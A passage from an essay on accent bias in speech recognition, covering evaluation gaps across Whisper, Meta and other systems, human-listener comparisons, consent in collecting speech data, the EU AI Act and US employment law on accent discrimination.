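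The choice is harder if the even model has a WER of 11% for both accents. The worst-off group now does better with the even model, so the third standard now supports using it. But suppose 800 of 1,000 customers have the first accent and each customer says 100 words. Switching from the uneven model to the even one would add 4,800 errors for the first group and remove 200 for the second, or 24 new errors for each one removed. A strict version of the third standard would justify the switch at any ratio. Most people would probably want some limit on that ratio, unless the second group's errors were much more serious.

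Companies rarely have to choose between two fixed models. Adding a low-rank correction for each accent, for example, reduced errors on second-language speech with almost no change for native speakers. A company that has tried such methods can better defend any remaining gap.

### Scarce data and the choice of tests

A developer may say that nobody is at fault for an accuracy gap caused by scarce data. A model can only learn from recordings that exist, and there are far fewer of Nkore-accented English than of American English.

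This is partly right, because a small team that fine-tunes Whisper had no say in OpenAI's choice of training data and may not be able to pay for new recordings. But much of the supply depends on developers' decisions about where to recruit speakers, whom to pay and how to divide a budget between accents. Giving each accent its population share of the training set isn't always efficient under the scaling formula, let alone fair.

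Developers also choose which accents to test. Metzger and colleagues went through the technical reports for the 16 systems they compared, from ten families, and listed the datasets each team used to test English recognition.

| System family | Developer | English evaluations | With accent diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | OpenAI | 14 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | NVIDIA | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSpeech | Mozilla | 6 | 2 |
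| Chirp 3 | Google | 9 | 1 |
| OWSM | Carnegie Mellon | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen-Audio | Alibaba | 3 | 1 |
| MMS | Meta | 5 | 0 |
| Omnilingual | Meta | 5 | 0 |
| SeamlessM4T | Meta | 1 | 0 |
| WavLM | Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| All | | 61 | 12 |

Whisper and Canary-Qwen account for seven of the 12 evaluations that considered accent diversity, and Meta's three model families account for none. The 61 evaluations used 24 families of benchmarks, the standard datasets that developers use to compare models. Seven of those benchmark families took varieties of English into account, so suitable tests were available.

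How a team uses a dataset also matters. Meta tested MMS on Common Voice but averaged the results over all its languages, so a large error on one English accent would hardly have moved the average. FLEURS, a multilingual test set, contains speech from recruited "native" speakers, and Metzger and colleagues report that its English sounds like mainstream American speech. A test in a hundred languages can therefore include less variety of English than an English-only test.

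Metzger and colleagues call this pattern a language policy. The usual benchmarks lead developers to favour American English, even though no rule requires it, because developers notice setbacks only on the speech they test.

The audit counts only published tests, and companies may run others in private. It also counts an evaluation the same whether it covers two accents or twenty, so 12 out of 61 is a rough measure of attention. Still, the count weakens the excuse that accented speech is scarce, because a test needs far less speech than training does. About 35 speakers per accent can be enough to detect a ten-point gap. Metzger and colleagues found 39 candidate datasets with several accents but could use only four, since many of the others lacked accent labels or first-language speakers for comparison, or needed permission that hadn't arrived. Tests on those four still revealed large gaps.

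Scarce data can excuse a gap that remains after a developer has checked for it and tried affordable remedies. It's a poor excuse for not checking, or for selling a recogniser without telling buyers which accents it handles badly. Buyers have some responsibility too. A hospital buying dictation software knows its doctors' accents better than the developer does, and can ask a few dozen doctors to try the software before installing it.

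### Human listeners as a comparison

Another defence of accent gaps is that some accents are harder to recognise. If they were harder for every listener, a gap might remain however well the developer collected data. Testing human listeners can partly check this, because if people can transcribe an accent accurately, the recording contains the information a recogniser needs.

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), published in *TESOL Quarterly*, tested Siri and Google Assistant on speech from second-language and other non-American speakers of English. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language. Five human experts transcribed one of the study's three datasets, which contained spoken test answers from 40 people whose first language was Arabic, Chinese, Korean or Spanish. The experts' accuracy did not show this bias. Kang (2026),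 in *L2 Intelligibility in the Contexts of AI and Globalization*, describes what seems to be part of the same research and reports that the experts transcribed at least 85% of the words correctly, while the assistants had especially high error rates on the Chinese accent and low ones on the Indian and Spanish accents.

This is evidence that the Chinese-accented recordings were clear enough to understand. It is weaker evidence that people in general have no accent gap, because the listeners were experts, who probably hear second-language English more often than most people do, and 40 speakers divided among four languages is a small enough sample that a modest gap could easily go unnoticed.

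Human listeners have accent gaps too. *Rethinking the multilingual advantage in accent perception* (Grixoni and Holmberg, 2026) found that accent strongly affected how much speech its listeners understood. This is consistent with some accents being harder to understand, but also with people, like models, doing worse on accents they have heard less.

A Dutch comparison gave a different result from the *TESOL Quarterly* study. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and speakers of Flemish (Belgian Dutch). The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech compared to AI-based ASR* (Popa) reports a lower WER on Flemish for the recognisers than for Dutch listeners,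 who heard 40 clips up to twice each. The listeners tended to misspell words or guess from context, while the recognisers more often wrote unrelated words.

If people find Flemish speech as hard as machines do, it seems unfair to blame the developer for every error. But Dutch listeners are a lenient comparison, because a listener from Antwerp would probably do much better than one from Amsterdam. A Flemish customer is entitled to compare the recogniser with people who know the accent. The tests were also small. For the part on children's speech, *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026) used 40 clips and 20 listeners from Huisman's social circle. Huisman and colleagues warn that the choice of test clips affects the conclusion, since the recognisers' results on these clips differed from their results on the full collection.

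*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) found no correlation between non-native speakers' level of Dutch and how accurately an older Dutch recogniser transcribed them, so poor command of the language may not explain errors on second-language speech. The paper attributes the errors to a mismatch between the speakers' accents and the speech used to train the recogniser. If that holds more widely, better grammar and vocabulary won't do much to improve speakers' transcripts.

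Some accents may be harder even for a well-designed model, as the results for the encoder trained only on French suggest. This would affect how much a developer can reasonably achieve, but not whether the speakers deserve a usable service. Similarly, the owner of an old building that is hard to make accessible may get more time or an exemption from some requirements, but the difficulty isn't the visitors' fault.

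### Misrecognition as disrespect

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that a persistent accent gap can be a form of disrespect as well as a source of errors. They first distinguish the neutral sense of "discriminate", in which every recogniser discriminates because it has to sort sounds into words, from the moral sense, in which discrimination wrongs people. They then ask when neutral discrimination becomes a moral wrong.

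Choi and Choi consider an accuracy gap unfair when three conditions hold together. The errors are systematic and persistent, as when a recogniser is 95% accurate for standard dialects but 70% accurate for African American English. They affect people whom society already treats badly because of how they speak. And those speakers can't easily avoid the errors, because an accent is immediately audible, closely tied to identity and hard to change. Choi and Choi say such a gap amounts to a message that these people's voices are less worth understanding.

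The second condition draws on the philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, in which a new decision builds on an earlier wrong and makes it worse. There is some evidence that second-language speakers are already at a disadvantage. In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 5,000 TED Talks and found that speakers with non-native accents got less attention from audiences, whatever the quality of the content. Worse subtitles would add to that disadvantage.

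Choi and Choi also describe a "temporal taxation", the extra time that some speakers spend repeating and correcting themselves. If one person orders a pizza in 30 seconds and another needs three minutes, a measure of completed orders would show no gap. Choi and Choi estimate that errors could add two to three minutes to a five-minute call for a speaker of African American English, which is about 12 corrections at 10 to 15 seconds each. With the error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020, that caller would have about 48 more errors than a white caller over 300 words, so the estimate assumes that most errors need no correction. The estimate isn't based on timed calls, but the proposal to measure the time people need is a good one, because WER leaves that time out.

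Choi and Choi argue that the disrespect lies in what developers do, in reply to the objection that a model has no attitudes and can't disrespect anyone. Developers collect speech mainly from standard speakers, don't publish results by dialect and leave other speakers to adapt. This argument works well against a company that never tested African American English, but less well against one that tested it, published the 25-point gap and is paying for new recordings. The second company's product still has a systematic gap, but it's hard to say that the company regards those voices as unworthy. The size of a gap therefore can't establish disrespect without some evidence of how the developer responded to it.

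The argument also doesn't cover every unfair gap. Speakers of a little-recorded accent that carries no stigma may have just as much trouble with a recogniser, but the errors don't compound an earlier injustice. A minimum-accuracy standard would still protect these speakers. Choi and Choi add a reason to give some gaps priority over others of the same size.

### Consent and the cost of collecting more speech

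Most remedies need more recordings of the people whom recognisers serve badly, and collecting them puts those people's privacy at risk. A voice can identify a person, and an accent label may reveal where their family comes from. The risk is greater in small groups. An acquaintance who knew a speaker's age and gender might well recognise them among the nine people under Common Voice's South Atlantic label. Others can also use the recordings for purposes the speakers never had in mind. Half a minute of speech is enough to adapt a synthesiser to someone's voice, and labelled dialect recordings collected to improve dictation could also train a tool for checking asylum claims.

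Lin and colleagues cite researchers who trained speech generation models on recordings of Indigenous languages and released them without consulting the speakers or their communities. Choi and Choi use the term "extraction" for a less obvious form of the problem, in which a company uses African American speech to make its recogniser more robust in general, but the people who supplied the speech still get poor results. Choi and Choi want speech communities to have a say in how companies collect and use their voices.

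*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on bias, cites Steven Bird's warning that including a language for the sake of fairness can repeat colonial habits of taking from its speakers. Researchers usually decide what counts as a fair result and then ask people for recordings. The review found no machine-learning papers in which the community itself led an audit or helped to define fairness.

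These concerns don't justify ending data collection. Three-quarters of the speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to contribute their voices. Developers can reduce the burden on speakers by starting with a test set, which needs only a few dozen people per accent and shows whether a larger collection is worth asking for. When asking for consent, developers should specify how the recordings may be used, including whether voice cloning or dialect identification is allowed. Speakers should be able to withdraw.

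Some communities will refuse to provide recordings, which may leave an accuracy gap that the developer can't close. That gap isn't unfair in the same way as one caused by neglect. But it would be wrong to penalize people for refusing. For example, a bank whose telephone system misunderstands them can still offer a keypad or a human operator.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which could include some accent labels, to detect and correct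 bias.

The Act sets no minimum number of speakers and no maximum accent gap. A provider could argue that 30 Scottish speakers are sufficiently representative, and a regulator or court would have to judge that against the system's purpose. Article 13 may be more useful to buyers, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people. An employer could see the results for second-language speakers before buying.

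These duties cover only high-risk uses. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate job candidates, score students, sort emergency calls or help officials examine asylum applications. Software that scores recorded interviews would normally count, and the German dialect software probably would too. An ordinary voice assistant or captioning service would not. A recogniser that only transcribes an interview for a human reader is borderline, because the Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

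The duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Older systems get more time. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply, so asylum applicants in Germany may wait years for any benefit.

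### US law on accent and national origin

No US federal law sets a general limit on accuracy gaps between accents. The main protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids larger employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law doesn't list accent, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, has long treated the linguistic characteristics of a national group as part of national origin.

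The leading case is *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1989. Manuel Fragante, who was born in the Philippines, scored highest of more than 700 people on a written test for a clerk's job at the city's vehicle licensing office. The interviewers turned him down because they found his accent hard to understand. The court sided with the city because the job involved talking to the public all day, but it said an employer may reject someone for an accent only if the accent materially interferes with the work.

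That rule gives the comparison with human listeners some legal weight. If a recogniser can't transcribe an applicant, the employer has learned very little about whether customers would understand the applicant. Rejecting the applicant on that basis would be hard to defend under *Fragante*, unless the job consisted of dictating to the software.

Applicants could also claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer can't show that it is necessary for the job. They would need evidence about who got hired, not just a higher WER. Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still bring these cases themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

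New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Choi and Choi want such audits to also measure the time and effort that different speakers need. The audits now compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass without anyone checking its results for second-language speakers.

Choi and Choi base their proposal for a broader duty on disability law. They argue that speech recognisers should handle different ways of speaking from the start, just as a building should have a ramp before anyone asks for one. The Americans with Disabilities Act already protects people whose speech differs because of a disability, such as some people who stammer. But a Scottish or Vietnamese accent isn't a disability, so applying the same duty to accents would require new legislation.
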